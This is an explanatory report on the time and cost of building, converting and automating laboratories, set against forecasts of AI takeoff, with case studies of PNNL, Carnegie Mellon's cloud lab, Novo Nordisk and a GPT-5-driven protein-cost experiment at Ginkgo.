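# The cost and time of multiplying laboratories and pilot plants

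## What it takes to copy a laboratory

AI systems can now propose experiments far faster than laboratories can carry them out. Whether money can buy enough new laboratories soon enough to matter depends on how long it takes to build, equip and staff one until people can trust its results. It also depends on how much of the wait for a discovery comes from a shortage of laboratories.

Many scientists already report a backlog of ideas to test. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. About 44% said that over two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The survey team recruited through online panels, which may have overrepresented heavy users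 of AI, so the shares among all scientists could be lower. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) similarly argues that the biggest question for science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

The planned experiments may not be the right ones. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects up to a decision point and asked them to choose the next step. Across 20 such tasks, the best two agents met about 41% of the grading criteria. The criteria follow what the laboratory actually decided, which may not have been the best choice, but the score is low enough to matter. Poor choices make each extra experiment less valuable, but they also increase the number of experiments a discovery takes, so they are not clearly a reason to want fewer laboratories.

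### Capacity, throughput and turnaround

Ten laboratories can run ten times as many experiments at once as one laboratory can, but each experiment takes as long as before. It helps to have separate terms for running more experiments at once and finishing each one sooner.

Experimental capacity is the number of experiments of a given kind that a facility, or the world, can run per unit of time. If a cake takes an hour to bake, ten ovens have a capacity of ten cakes an hour. Throughput is the number of experiments finished per week, which falls below capacity whenever ovens stand empty. Turnaround time is the time from starting an experiment to having its result, which is one hour in the bakery regardless of the number of ovens. Dependent rounds are batches of experiments that must run in sequence because the researcher uses the results of each batch to design the next. A baker who adjusts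 the sugar after each round of tasting and needs five rounds to get the recipe right needs five hours, even with a hundred ovens. Using the ovens to try a hundred sugar levels in the first hour may reduce the number of rounds.

Suppose a thousand experiments each take a week, and one laboratory can run ten at a time. If the experiments are independent, a hundred laboratories can finish in one week what would take one laboratory a hundred weeks. If they must run in ten rounds of a hundred, with each round depending on the one before, ten laboratories take ten weeks, and adding ninety more saves no time.

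Trammell (2026) calls this property "serial depth" in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Trammell's example is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. This can't be done in ten minutes, however many engineers work on it, because someone has to find, install and test each improvement, probably over several rounds. A good enough simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes in parallel, so better tools could loosen the limit. The limit also varies by field. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts mathematics, where a computer can often check a candidate solution at once and for almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative.

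### From an empty site to a trusted result

A new laboratory begins with a site and a written description of the rooms, services and equipment the building needs, including which rooms must adjoin. Northwestern University's *Project Timing Overview* allows two to six months to prepare that description for a large university project. If the laboratory needs more electricity, gas or water than the local mains can supply, Lab Design News' *Construction Guide for Start-Ups Planning to Expand* says that an upgrade may take significant additional time.

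A new laboratory needs a building permit and operating permits. The building permit has to wait until the drawings are finished. Operating permits cover what the laboratory will do, such as discharging waste water into the public sewer, and a company needs them even if it rents a finished laboratory. According to *Build-Out*, an online guide for biotechnology start-ups, operating permits usually take two to three months, and a sewer permit can take up to five.

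Architects first settle the sizes and positions of rooms, then engineers place the ducts, pipes and sockets, and finally the team produces the drawings from which contractors price and build. Northwestern's ranges for these design stages add up to 8 to 14 months. Rushing them can cause problems later, because laboratories pack an unusual amount of ventilation, plumbing and cabling into one building. The National Research Council's *Laboratory Design, Construction, and Renovation* (2000) reports that a Veterans Administration study found poor coordination among such systems to be a frequent reason for changes during construction.

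Builders then put up the shell (the foundations, frame, walls and roof) and begin the fit-out, which adds the air handling, power, gases, drains and benches needed for a working laboratory. *Build-Out* allows nine months to construct a laboratory inside an existing shell.

Equipment must be ordered long before the fit-out ends. Lead time, the time from order to delivery, is 6 to 12 months or more for laboratory air handlers, emergency generators and autoclaves (steam sterilisers), according to EDIS, a construction contractor. Contractors benefit when clients commit early, but Lab Manager, a trade magazine, also advises buying items with long lead times while the design is still under way.

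Installation can start once the rooms are ready. Software integration follows, which means connecting the instruments to the programs that schedule work and store data. This is a small job in a laboratory where people carry samples between benches, but a very large one in a self-driving laboratory, an automated laboratory in which an algorithm also chooses the next experiment. The chemist Alán Aspuru-Guzik said in 2023 that such a laboratory takes years to build and then runs like a Ferrari (quoted in Ball 2026, *Must Go Faster*).

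Commissioning tests whether the building and its equipment work together as designed. *Build-Out* calls it the stage companies most often overlook, because the place already looks finished. The National Research Council advises against letting anyone move in until engineers have tested the fire alarms, fume-hood ventilation, emergency showers and similar safety systems. Validation, which regulators often require, is documented proof that the equipment and process give the intended result every time. A research laboratory that doesn't have to satisfy a regulator still needs a simpler version, in which staff run experiments whose results they already know.

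Those staff also need training. Scientists can learn the methods beforehand in an existing laboratory, but technicians can only learn the new building's quirks on site. Buildout time runs from the decision to build until trained people, using tested equipment, get the first result that others would act on.

Published schedules tend to stop earlier. *Build-Out* counts 19 months from an empty shell to occupancy. The phases Northwestern lists for a large project total 17 to 52 months. The university leaves buying and installing scientific equipment to the research group, so some of that work may add more time.

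### Which steps can overlap

Some of these steps can overlap. In *From Blueprints to Buildings*, Galgana-Wood describes contractors pricing a project while the authorities review the permit application. Small projects can merge some design phases. To save time, a client can also use what the National Research Council calls "early packages", in which the designers finish the drawings for excavation, foundations and frame first, and builders start on those while the interior is still being designed. This adds risk, because a late change to the rooms may no longer fit the frame.

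Other steps have a fixed order for physical reasons. Builders have to lay the floor before anyone can install a microscope, and fit the ducts before anyone can commission the air system.

The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and it sets the earliest possible finish. *Ten Best Practices*, scheduling guidance from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), uses it together with float, the time a step can slip before it delays the end date. The made-up schedule below, for a laboratory in an existing shell, shows both. Times are in months from the decision to build.

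| Step | Duration | Must wait for | Start | Finish | Float |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site and requirements | 1 | – | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Outline design | 2 | Site and requirements | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Detailed design | 2 | Outline design | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Building permit and pricing | 2 | Detailed design | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Fit-out | 8 | Building permit and pricing | 7 | 15 | 0 |
| Instrument orders and delivery | 10 | Outline design | 3 | 13 | 2 |
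| Hiring and training | 6 | Site and requirements | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Operating permits | 5 | Detailed design | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Installation and software | 2 | Fit-out, instruments, staff | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| Commissioning | 1 | Installation and software | 17 | 18 | 0 |
| Validation and first trusted result | 3 | Commissioning, operating permits | 18 | 21 | 0 |

The durations add up to 42 months, but the laboratory produces its first trusted result after 21 because half of the work happens alongside the rest. The steps with zero float form the critical path. Paying the instrument maker to deliver a month early would not bring that result forward, since the room would not be ready for the instruments.

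Paying the builders to finish sooner is better value, up to a point. If they cut the fit-out from eight months to five, the rooms are ready at month 12, but the instruments still arrive at month 13, so the client gains only two of the three months it paid for. Instrument delivery is then on the critical path, and spending more on the builders is wasted unless the instruments also come sooner.

### Four ways to add capacity

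The quickest option is to run existing laboratories for longer hours. A week has 168 hours and a normal working week about 40, so a laboratory that never closes has roughly four times the working hours. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes automated laboratories that already run around the clock. The gain is smaller where the slow part already runs unattended, as when cells grow overnight in an incubator. Night work can still shorten turnaround time a little, because a sample that is ready at midnight no longer waits for the morning.

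Converting existing rooms is slower, though it avoids building a shell and may avoid much of the fit-out. *Build-Out* gives three months of construction for a moderate renovation of an existing facility, a third of the time it gives for fitting out an empty shell. Whatever the rooms were used for before has to move or stop. The National Research Council notes that a complex renovation, with groups of researchers moving out and back in stages, can cost about as much as a new building.

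Copying a working laboratory means building another with the same drawings, equipment list, software and written procedures. Most of the saving is in design. Without design work, the made-up schedule would shrink only from 21 months to 17, because permits, construction, delivery and testing would take as long as before. Ten copies started together would also take 17 months, if there were enough builders, instruments and trained people for all ten. Together they would have ten times the capacity of one laboratory, with the same turnaround time.

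The remaining option is to build a larger or different facility. A larger one spreads the cost of its air plant and support staff over more experiments. A different one might use a faster measuring method, or it might be a pilot plant, a small working version of an industrial process built to learn what bench experiments cannot show. This option is the main way new construction can cut turnaround time, but it usually takes the longest to bring into use because there is no proven design to repeat and the staff have to discover the faults themselves.

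### Why months or years matter for AI takeoff

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The usual argument for a short takeoff is that AI systems that can do AI research will produce better AI systems, which will then do the research faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff "fast" only if it takes minutes, hours or days, while LessWrong's *AI takeoff* allows a "hard" takeoff to last for months. For questions about buildings, the useful sense of "fast" is months or a few years, because construction takes longer than hours or days.

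Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that during 2027 a company would probably rather keep its AI systems that do research than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, is more sceptical.

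AI research runs mostly on computers, so such forecasts could come true without any new chemistry benches, but someone has to physically make and test new medicines and materials. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) suggest that some kinds of technological progress may not speed up until there is more physical infrastructure for experiments. They estimate that building a new factory takes one to two years, and expect that building one in weeks would cost far more.

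Suppose a takeoff lasts one year and the made-up laboratory, which takes 21 months from order to first trusted result, is typical. If it is ordered on the first day, it gives that result nine months after the takeoff ends. Until then, every physical experiment has to use a building that already existed or was well under way when the takeoff began. If buildout took five months, two generations of laboratories could open within the year, and the designers of the second could learn from the first. A five-year takeoff would leave room for two generations even at 21 months each.

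Someone who expects a takeoff in 2029 can order laboratories in 2027 and have them running in time, at the risk of paying for them and leaving them idle if the forecast is wrong.

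## Rooms and buildings: conversion against new construction

Anyone who orders laboratories ahead of demand first has to choose between converting existing rooms and putting up new buildings. Conversion has taken from four months to three years in recent American projects, and the time seems to depend largely on whether the rooms already had the ventilation, power and drainage a laboratory needs.

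### What a laboratory needs that an office doesn't

Ventilation is the biggest item. An office building can filter and recirculate most of its air. A room where people handle solvents or microbes usually can't, so its fans draw in outdoor air, heat or cool it, and exhaust it above the roof after a single pass, often replacing the room's air six to ten times an hour. Fume hoods, the glass-fronted cabinets in which chemists handle toxic vapours, need even more air. A hood with an opening 5 feet wide and 1.5 feet high, drawing air in at 100 feet a minute, removes 750 cubic feet a minute, enough to empty a small room of 2,000 cubic feet in under three minutes. The exhaust ducts have to run to the roof, and a building designed as offices may have no space for them.

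Freezers full of samples, and experiments that run for weeks, need a generator in case the mains fail. Chemical and biological waste needs its own drains, storage and sterilisers. GLY's *Life Science*, a building contractor's list of past work, describes a tenant's second round of alterations, which added four vertical exhaust ducts, a generator, a power supply unit and an air handler for the fourth floor. Air handlers and generators also have long lead times.

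Sensitive microscopes also need protection from vibration, because footsteps or a passing lorry can blur the image. Interference Technology's *New DOE Lab to Feature EMI Shielding* describes a wing that keeps out vibration, noise and electromagnetic interference. The $4.96 million contract paid for 10,500 square feet but only eight rooms.

That wing is at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government research centre in Richland, Washington. PNNL has also ordered offices and laboratories for the same campus, so comparing their prices is fairer than most such comparisons. The Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business (2016) gives the price of an office building there, and the Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business (2019) gives the price of a laboratory building, the Energy Sciences Center. Sweetspot's tender listing, *RFP for PNNL Microbial Molecular Phenotyping Capability (M2PC) Facility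 Design/Build Construction*, gives two more recent prices, one for M2PC, an automated microbiology laboratory at PNNL, and one for a fisheries laboratory that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) planned elsewhere in the state.

| Building | Price | Area (sq ft) | Per sq ft | Per sq m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNNL offices, 2015 contract | $9.5 million | 26,000 | $365 | $3,900 |
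| Energy Sciences Center, 2019 contract | $64.2 million | 110,000–145,000 | $440–580 | $4,800–6,300 |
| M2PC building, 2025 tender | up to $30 million | 34,500 | $870 | $9,400 |
| NOAA laboratories and offices, 2025 estimate | $25–35 million | 24,000 | $1,040–1,460 | $11,200–15,700 |

The Energy Sciences Center cost 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per square foot as the offices. Three years of inflation account for part of the difference, but the building also contains desk space, which lowers its average cost. M2PC's price is 2.4 times that of the offices, but building costs rose a great deal in the decade between the two.

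The builder's contract is also only part of the full cost. PNNL (2021) put the full cost of the Energy Sciences Center at $90 million. For the Grid Storage Launchpad, another research building, the contract was $52.9 million and the full cost $75 million. The contract was about 70% of the full cost for both buildings.

New laboratory buildings take roughly two to three years to build. NOAA allowed about 700 days from the award of its contract. Novartis began building a 466,000-square-foot research centre in San Diego in February 2026, and ChemDiv's *Novartis Begins Construction on New Global Research Facility in San Diego* (2026) gives 2029 as the opening date. Conversions need less building work, three to nine months according to *Build-Out*. Their prices are harder to determine because the totals owners announce usually include the instruments.

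### One room and one building at Pacific Northwest

PNNL has tried both conversion and new construction for the same kind of laboratory, with automation from the same supplier, the Boston biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Both laboratories belong to the Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory (EMSL), a part of PNNL that is open to outside scientists. They are for phenotyping microbes, which means measuring traits such as how fast the microbes grow and which nutrients they prefer.

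The smaller laboratory, the Anaerobic Microbial Phenotyping Platform or AMP2, went into an existing 1,800-square-foot room. It has 18 devices in an oxygen-free chamber, with robotic arms that carry samples between them. Ginkgo Bioworks' *Accelerating Microbial Research for the Bioeconomy* (2025) announced the $4.66 million contract on 30 July. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, commissioned AMP2 on 4 December, 127 days later.

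That was a ceremony; Rickey, in *Department of Energy, PNNL Partner to Power the Nation's Bioeconomy*, expected operations to begin by January. Most outside researchers have to wait longer. Visick (2025), in *AI takes center stage in PNNL's new biotech lab*, writes that AMP2 would spend 2026 on projects for the Genesis Mission, a federal programme applying AI to science, and take proposals from the wider research community in 2027.

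The larger laboratory, M2PC, will have more than 100 connected instruments in a new building attached to EMSL. PNNL split the work into a building contract, capped at $30 million in the tender, and a $47 million automation contract with Ginkgo. The building's planned floor area is 34,500 square feet in the tender and 30,800 in EMSL's *Microbial Molecular Phenotyping Capability (M2PC)*. The table below uses 32,000, the figure from Rickey and Visick.

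| | AMP2 | M2PC |
|---|---|---|
| Space | 1,800 sq ft, existing room | about 32,000 sq ft, new building |
| Connected devices | 18 | more than 100 |
| Building contract | – | up to $30 million |
| Automation contract | $4.66 million | $47 million |
| Contracts per sq ft (per sq m) | $2,590 ($27,900) | $2,410 ($25,900) |
| Automation per device | $259,000 | up to $470,000 |
| Contract to first users | about 5 months | 3 to 4 years (expected) |

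The two contract totals are close per square foot, but they cover different things. AMP2's covers the equipment but not the room. M2PC's covers a whole building, including support laboratories with fewer machines, and its automation alone comes to about $1,470 per square foot. AMP2's automation cost more per square foot but less per device. Square feet are a poor unit for comparing automated laboratories, because so much of the money goes into the machines.

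The Department of Energy's *Biological and Environmental Research FY 2027 Congressional Justification* puts the whole cost of M2PC at $122 million, or about $3,800 per square foot. The total is $45 million more than the two main contracts, for the building and automation, combined.

Most of M2PC's timetable comes before building work. The Department of Energy agreed in April 2021 that the laboratory was needed. The conceptual design was ready in June 2022, and approval to start construction came in September 2025. Officials broke ground on 20 October 2026, five and a half years after the first approval. Under the tender, the building is due by May 2028, about 19 months after groundbreaking. EMSL expects to admit users in the 2029 fiscal year, which begins in October 2028.

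The Department of Energy expects to complete the project in the last quarter of 2031, a date that probably includes a generous margin. To pass, M2PC must show that it can run at least 500 experiments a week, and the goal is 2,000. The department pays for the project in yearly instalments, with $19 million in each of the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years and $35 million requested for 2027. A company with all the money in hand could probably have moved faster.

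The gap between AMP2's five months and M2PC's three or four years overstates the time saved by using an existing room. M2PC has nearly 18 times the floor area and will do more kinds of work, including detailed analysis of the proteins and other molecules that microbes make. It also had to pass the department's staged approvals for large projects. AMP2's five months are counted from the announcement of the contract, when Ginkgo and EMSL had already designed the system, and its price excludes any work on the room. AMP2 is finished, but M2PC's dates are forecasts and could slip.

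Still, comparing AMP2 with M2PC gives a rough idea of the value of serviced rooms. Six copies of AMP2 would have 108 devices, about as many as M2PC, and would cost $28 million at AMP2's price. If EMSL had another 9,000 square feet of suitable rooms and Ginkgo could build the copies at the same time, they could be running within months. They couldn't replace M2PC, since they would lack its analytical instruments, but they would add a lot of capacity for growing and testing microbes.

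### Carnegie Mellon's late cloud lab

Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh also avoided constructing a new building, but with less success. In August 2021 it announced a $40 million cloud lab, an automated laboratory where users submit experiments as software instructions. The university already owned the building, and its partner, Emerald Cloud Lab, already ran a similar laboratory in South San Francisco. Castellanos (2021) reported that construction would start that autumn and that the laboratory would be ready by summer 2022.

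It opened in spring 2024, more than a year and a half late. If work started on time, the project took about two and a half years instead of less than one.

By January 2023 the university expected construction to finish by May and full operation to begin that autumn. Tradeline's *Carnegie Mellon to Open First-Ever Academic Cloud Lab* (2023) reported these new dates but gave no reason for the delay. Shortages of building materials and electronics, common in 2021 and 2022, may have contributed, but this is a guess.

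The expected end of construction slipped by 8 to 11 months, to May 2023, and the rest of the delay came after that. In November 2023, Carnegie Mellon University showed workshop visitors around the laboratory and described more than 130 unique pieces of equipment, but it still described researchers' access as still to come. The last few months probably went into getting the machines to work together, though some of the building work may also have overrun.

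The laboratory was delayed for a long time even though it used an existing building and came close to copying a proven design, which should save design time. Tradeline describes it as a mirror of Emerald's own laboratory, slightly larger and with 12 additional instruments. Emerald's trained technicians were to run it for the first few years.

Strada's *The World's First University Cloud Lab*, the architect's account, gives the size as 16,551 square feet of laboratory plus 2,700 of offices. The $40 million comes to about $2,400 per square foot of laboratory ($26,000 per square metre), or $200,000 for each of the roughly 200 instruments, rooms included. That is less than AMP2 cost per device without a room, probably because a general chemistry and biology laboratory has many simple instruments. Operating costs are extra, at an estimated $3.5 million a year.

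### Novo's site in Massachusetts

In December 2026 the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk opened a research site in Waltham, near Boston, with an automated laboratory that can run experiments around the clock. *Novo Invests US$250m in AI-Powered Research Lab Facility* (Robinson, 2026) gives the investment as $250 million and the size as 200,000 square feet, which makes a current private price of $1,250 per square foot ($13,500 per square metre).

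The true price per square foot could be higher, because sources disagree about the building's area. The Real Deal's *Ozempic maker joins Alexandria's Greater Boston life sciences campus* (2023) reported that Novo had leased the whole building, at 166,000 square feet. With that area, the price would be about $1,500 per square foot.

Novo's total combines building and equipment costs. If the rooms had cost as much per square foot as M2PC's building, they would account for about $174 million and the equipment for the other $76 million. The real split could be quite different, because Novo rents the building and its landlord, Alexandria Real Estate Equities, may have paid for part of the conversion. Offices, which cost less than laboratories, also take up some of the floor.

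The building used to house Verizon Labs, the telephone company's research arm, according to the biotechnology news outlet GEN. Novo signed the lease by December 2023, and Tradeline's *Novo Nordisk Partners with Alexandria Real Estate Equities on Waltham R&D Facility* (2024) expected it to move in during 2025. The official opening came about three years after the lease, although some staff may have moved in earlier. Novartis has allowed about as long between groundbreaking and opening for a new building more than twice the size. The comparison understates the time new construction takes, because Novartis had its design ready before groundbreaking, but converting a whole building still clearly takes more than a few months.

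Another drug maker, Eli Lilly, paid more for a similar project. GEN reports that Lilly's genetic medicine institute, in a 334,000-square-foot former sweet factory in Boston, cost an estimated $700 million. That is about $2,100 per square foot ($22,600 per square metre).

### How much laboratory space stands empty

The United States, at least, has plenty of empty space to convert, because developers built heavily during the biotechnology boom of the early 2020s and then demand fell. *Boston Metro Life Science Figures Q2 2026* (CBRE, 2026) puts laboratory vacancy in Greater Boston at 28.7%. *'It's just survival now'* (Maddox, 2026) gives a rate of 31.1% for laboratory and manufacturing space across Massachusetts in mid-2026, more than 11 times the rate at the end of 2021. The San Francisco Bay Area also has a glut. The combined vacancy rate for Boston, the Bay Area and San Diego is near 27%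 (Cornfield, 2026, *Life Sciences Vacancy Near 27% for Three Biggest U.S. Hubs*).

Boston has 56.3 million square feet of laboratory space, according to CBRE data in GlobeSt's *Life Sciences Markets Show Early Signs of Recovery as Vacancy Eases* (2026), so about 16 million are empty. Area Development's *From Reset to Readiness* (2026) reports roughly 200 million square feet of rental life-science space nationwide, of which 23.5%, or about 47 million, is vacant.

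Filling all 47 million would increase the occupied space by about 31% overall and by 40% in Boston. If the new laboratories worked like the old ones, experimental capacity in those buildings would rise by the same share. That is a large gain without new buildings, but far less than a tenfold increase. Running laboratories day and night, or packing benches closer together as at Carnegie Mellon, could get more out of the same floor space.

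Some of the empty space is also bare floor that would need a full fit-out, whereas a tenant could move into a finished suite quite soon. A developer completed a 335,000-square-foot laboratory building in Lexington, near Boston, in 2025 and then added such suites to attract tenants. None came, and the building went up for sale (Adams, 2026, *Vacant Lexington Lab Building Hits Market*).

The surplus has begun to shrink. GlobeSt's *Life Sciences Sector Begins Recovery After Sharp Correction in Lab Space* (2026) reports that the space on offer nationwide grew by about 40 million square feet in five years, then fell by about 2 million from mid-2025. At that rate the surplus would last for many years, but demand can change quickly. It rose by nearly 50% in 2026 (Cornfield, *U.S. Lab Demand Surges Nearly 50% in 2026*, 2026). The new tenants include companies that combine AI with automated laboratories.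 One of them, Lila Sciences, took the largest lease in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the third quarter of 2025, at 235,500 square feet (Lincoln Property Company, *Q3 2025 Lab Market Report*, 2025).

Other places have no surplus. In Scotland, companies were looking for about 497,000 square feet of laboratory and office space in the first half of 2026, but only 396,000 were available, according to Scottish Enterprise's *Life Sciences Property Supply and Demand Analysis* (2026). The balance may differ in the larger English clusters around London, Oxford and Cambridge.

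Where space is available, rent is a small part of a laboratory's cost. CBRE's *Lab market sees increase in renewal activity* (2026) gives an average rent of $79.34 per square foot a year in Greater Boston, before taxes, insurance and upkeep. Rent for a laboratory the size of Carnegie Mellon's would be about $1.3 million a year, compared with $40 million to build and equip it. Filling all 47 million vacant square feet with copies of that laboratory would cost about $114 billion and require about 570,000 instruments.

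## Automation: robots, software and cloud labs

In most laboratories, people load samples by hand and carry them from one instrument to the next, so a laboratory that adds instruments also needs more people or longer hours to use them. Robots can do this work and keep going at night, but engineers first have to get the robots working together, which is often slow.

### How an automated laboratory runs a protocol

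Ginkgo Bioworks has run one protocol, or experimental recipe, thousands of times at Nebula, its automated laboratory in Boston. Robots mix DNA and other ingredients with an extract of broken-open bacteria, and the bacteria's protein-making machinery keeps working in the mixture, a process called cell-free protein synthesis. The test protein glows green, which makes it easy to measure.

Users of Ginkgo's cloud lab first submit a protocol in ordinary language, and a software agent then checks whether the machines can carry it out and what it will cost, according to Hoodline's *Boston Biotech Ginkgo Dumps Benches for Robot Labs and Cloud Cash* (2026). Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that prices start at $39 a run.

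Scheduling software assigns each step of a protocol to a machine and a time. Ginkgo Automation's *End-to-end Lab Automation Solutions* describes interleaving several users' protocols, so that one person's samples can go into the plate reader while another's sit in the incubator. Michigan Public's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (2026) describes a visit to a lab where a big colour-coded screen at the front of the room shows the day's schedule.

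The samples travel in plates, which are plastic trays with 96, 384 or 1,536 small wells, each tray about the size of an index card. Plates have a standard footprint, so the same gripper can hold plates from different makers. At Nebula each instrument has its own cart, with a robotic arm and a length of track. The arm lifts a plate off the track, puts it into the instrument and later returns it to the track.

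Filling one plate for the protein protocol takes three machines, because thick liquids and tiny volumes need different methods. One adds the same buffer to every well and adds the bacterial extract at the end. Another uses pulses of sound to eject tiny droplets of the ingredients that differ from well to well. A third adds the DNA.

The plate then goes into an incubator at 30°C, usually for 20 hours. Afterwards a plate reader shines light on each well and measures the green glow. Some wells hold known amounts of the protein, so the software can convert brightness into a concentration. It sends the results to the person or AI model that designed the experiment, and the next round of design can begin.

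When a machine jams or runs out of an ingredient, someone has to find the fault and restart the work. Ginkgo's engineers can often do this through cameras and remote controls. Ginkgo Automation advertises that its support service resolves 80–90% of system errors remotely, while the rest need a person in the room.

### Fixed work cells, carts and their prices

The older kind of automation is the work cell, a group of instruments arranged around a robot arm for one workflow. *Scales of Instrumentation and Automation* (2026), a blog post by a Ginkgo employee, contrasts it with a laboratory whose instruments can serve any workflow that needs them.

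Specialised systems are very good at repetition. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week in a former sports shop in Salt Lake City, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*. Its robots treat cells in 1,536-well plates and photograph them. At one experiment per well, the maximum rate is about one plate every seven minutes, day and night.

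A fixed system may have to be redesigned when the experiment needs a different test, plate layout or container. Ginkgo Bioworks' blog post *What is an autonomous lab?* gives this as the reason many automated systems sit underused. With carts, engineers can add an instrument by connecting another cart to the track. Ginkgo sells the carts, so it has an interest in making fixed systems sound worse than they are. A reader commented under the post that most biotechnology companies run too few samples to justify spending millions on full automation of any kind.

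Carts let a laboratory grow quickly. In November 2025, Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo provides an update on its third quarter financial results* reported that the company was about to have 46 major instruments on 36 carts. In August 2026, its *Ginkgo provides an update on its second quarter financial results* (2026) reported more than 100 robots. If each cart has one robot, the laboratory nearly tripled in nine months. Ginkgo spent only $4.6 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, so it probably already owned many of the instruments, which a newcomer would have to buy.

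The table gives rough prices, from a single robot to a full line. The first price is an order-of-magnitude estimate for a basic robot such as the Opentrons OT-2.

| System | Price | Devices | Price per device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic pipetting robot | roughly $10,000 | 1 | roughly $10,000 |
| Innovative Genomics Institute's set-up for cattle gut microbes | $1 million | – | – |
| AMP2 at Pacific Northwest | $4.66 million | 18 | $259,000 |
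| M2PC's automation at Pacific Northwest | $47 million | 97 | $485,000 |

A basic robot can pipette, but a person still has to carry the plate to the next machine. The price per device in the larger systems also covers things like robotic arms, track, software and engineers' time. The instruments in these systems are more advanced too, so the table doesn't isolate the cost of connecting them.

### Six rounds in six months

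In 2025 OpenAI and Ginkgo tested how well an AI model could use such a laboratory. Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robots and told it to make the green protein as cheaply as possible (*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*). Each plate tested 78 recipes in four wells each. Over six rounds, GPT-5 designed plates, received the results and designed more.

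| Round | Plates | Recipes | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | Designs from GPT-5's general knowledge alone |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra ingredients, at GPT-5's suggestion |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, data analysis tools, a rival group's paper, better DNA and extract |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Same approach as round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Scoring of GPT-5's reasoning against experts' criteria |

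These rounds used 480 plates. The whole project used more than 580 plates and tested 36,000 recipes in six months.

The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 that a Stanford group had achieved, and gave 27% more protein per litre. Only part of the improvement came from GPT-5, because the team also improved the DNA and the bacterial extract partway through. The DNA and extract make up most of the cost, and the standard protocol already used less of both than the Stanford recipe did. GPT-5's recipes helped get more protein out of these smaller amounts.

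The $422 figure comes from small tubes filled by hand. In the robots' 384-well plates, the same recipe made about a tenth as much protein per litre, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture. When the team tried another top recipe on 12 other proteins, only six appeared in easily visible amounts.

Smith and colleagues don't give the length of each round, but the last three took two months, or about three weeks each. The first three therefore took about six weeks each. Incubation usually took only 20 hours, or up to 30 when the laboratory was busy, and GPT-5 needed about an hour to analyse the results and propose new experiments. With several more hours to fill and read the plates, a small round could take about a day and a half, so six could fit into nine days.

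Much of the remaining time probably went on problems that people had to solve. In the first round, results from wells with the same recipe often varied by more than 40%. Some ingredients were coming out of solution and others were hard to dispense accurately, so staff changed the stock solutions and tested them by hand. They also had to find suppliers for the ingredients GPT-5 proposed, and after the third round they changed the DNA and the way they made the extract.

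The laboratory also had other users, so a shortage of machines may have added to the delay. But the last three rounds averaged only about four plates a day, which is a light load for such a large laboratory. A second Nebula would have shortened any queues, but it wouldn't have made the protein form faster or solved the problems with the ingredients.

People also did a lot of routine work. Ginkgo's staff grew the bacteria, made the extract, mixed the stock solutions and wrote all the robots' protocols. Eight people loaded and unloaded materials or did manual experiments, and six monitored the laboratory remotely. GPT-5 could choose recipes only within limits the staff had set, and a program rejected any design that broke them. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors. On one of them, a unit conversion mistake left every well with only the sugars glucose and ribose.

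### Why integration can take longer than delivery

Manufacturers can build and ship a hundred instruments at the same time, but nobody can test the whole line until the last one arrives and works. Some problems appear only when the machines run together, and engineers may have to solve them one after another.

Each instrument has its own control software, and some makers never intended another computer to operate their instruments. At the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in Berkeley, California, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it. A robot arm also needs each instrument's exact position, and it may miss an instrument that someone has moved by a few millimetres.

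If engineers had to write a separate hand-off for every pair of instruments, a laboratory with 10 instruments would need 45 hand-offs and one with 97 would need 4,656. With a shared track and shared software, each instrument needs only one connection, which is the main technical argument for carts. Ginkgo Bioworks' *Automation designed to adapt* contrasts this approach with waiting months for a custom-engineered change.

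Even with standard connections between instruments, the chemistry still has to be worked out. In the OpenAI study, solutions precipitated or dispensed badly even though the robots, track and software already worked. Much of the delay at Carnegie Mellon's cloud lab also came after construction was scheduled to end. Once a platform is working, new protocols can be added faster, and Ginkgo says it now adds them to Nebula every week.

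### Laboratories that build some of their own automation

In 2023 the chemist Alán Aspuru-Guzik said that a self-driving laboratory takes years to build. He has since helped to develop AI agents that do some of the integration. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to work out what an experiment needs, write the missing software and teach robots the movements.

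The agent first builds a digital twin, a three-dimensional simulation of the laboratory in which the machines accept the same commands as the real ones. Researchers supply photographs, the instruments' model numbers and access to their controls. The agent finds or makes a three-dimensional model of each machine, then uses a camera on the robot's wrist to correct the machine's position in the simulation.

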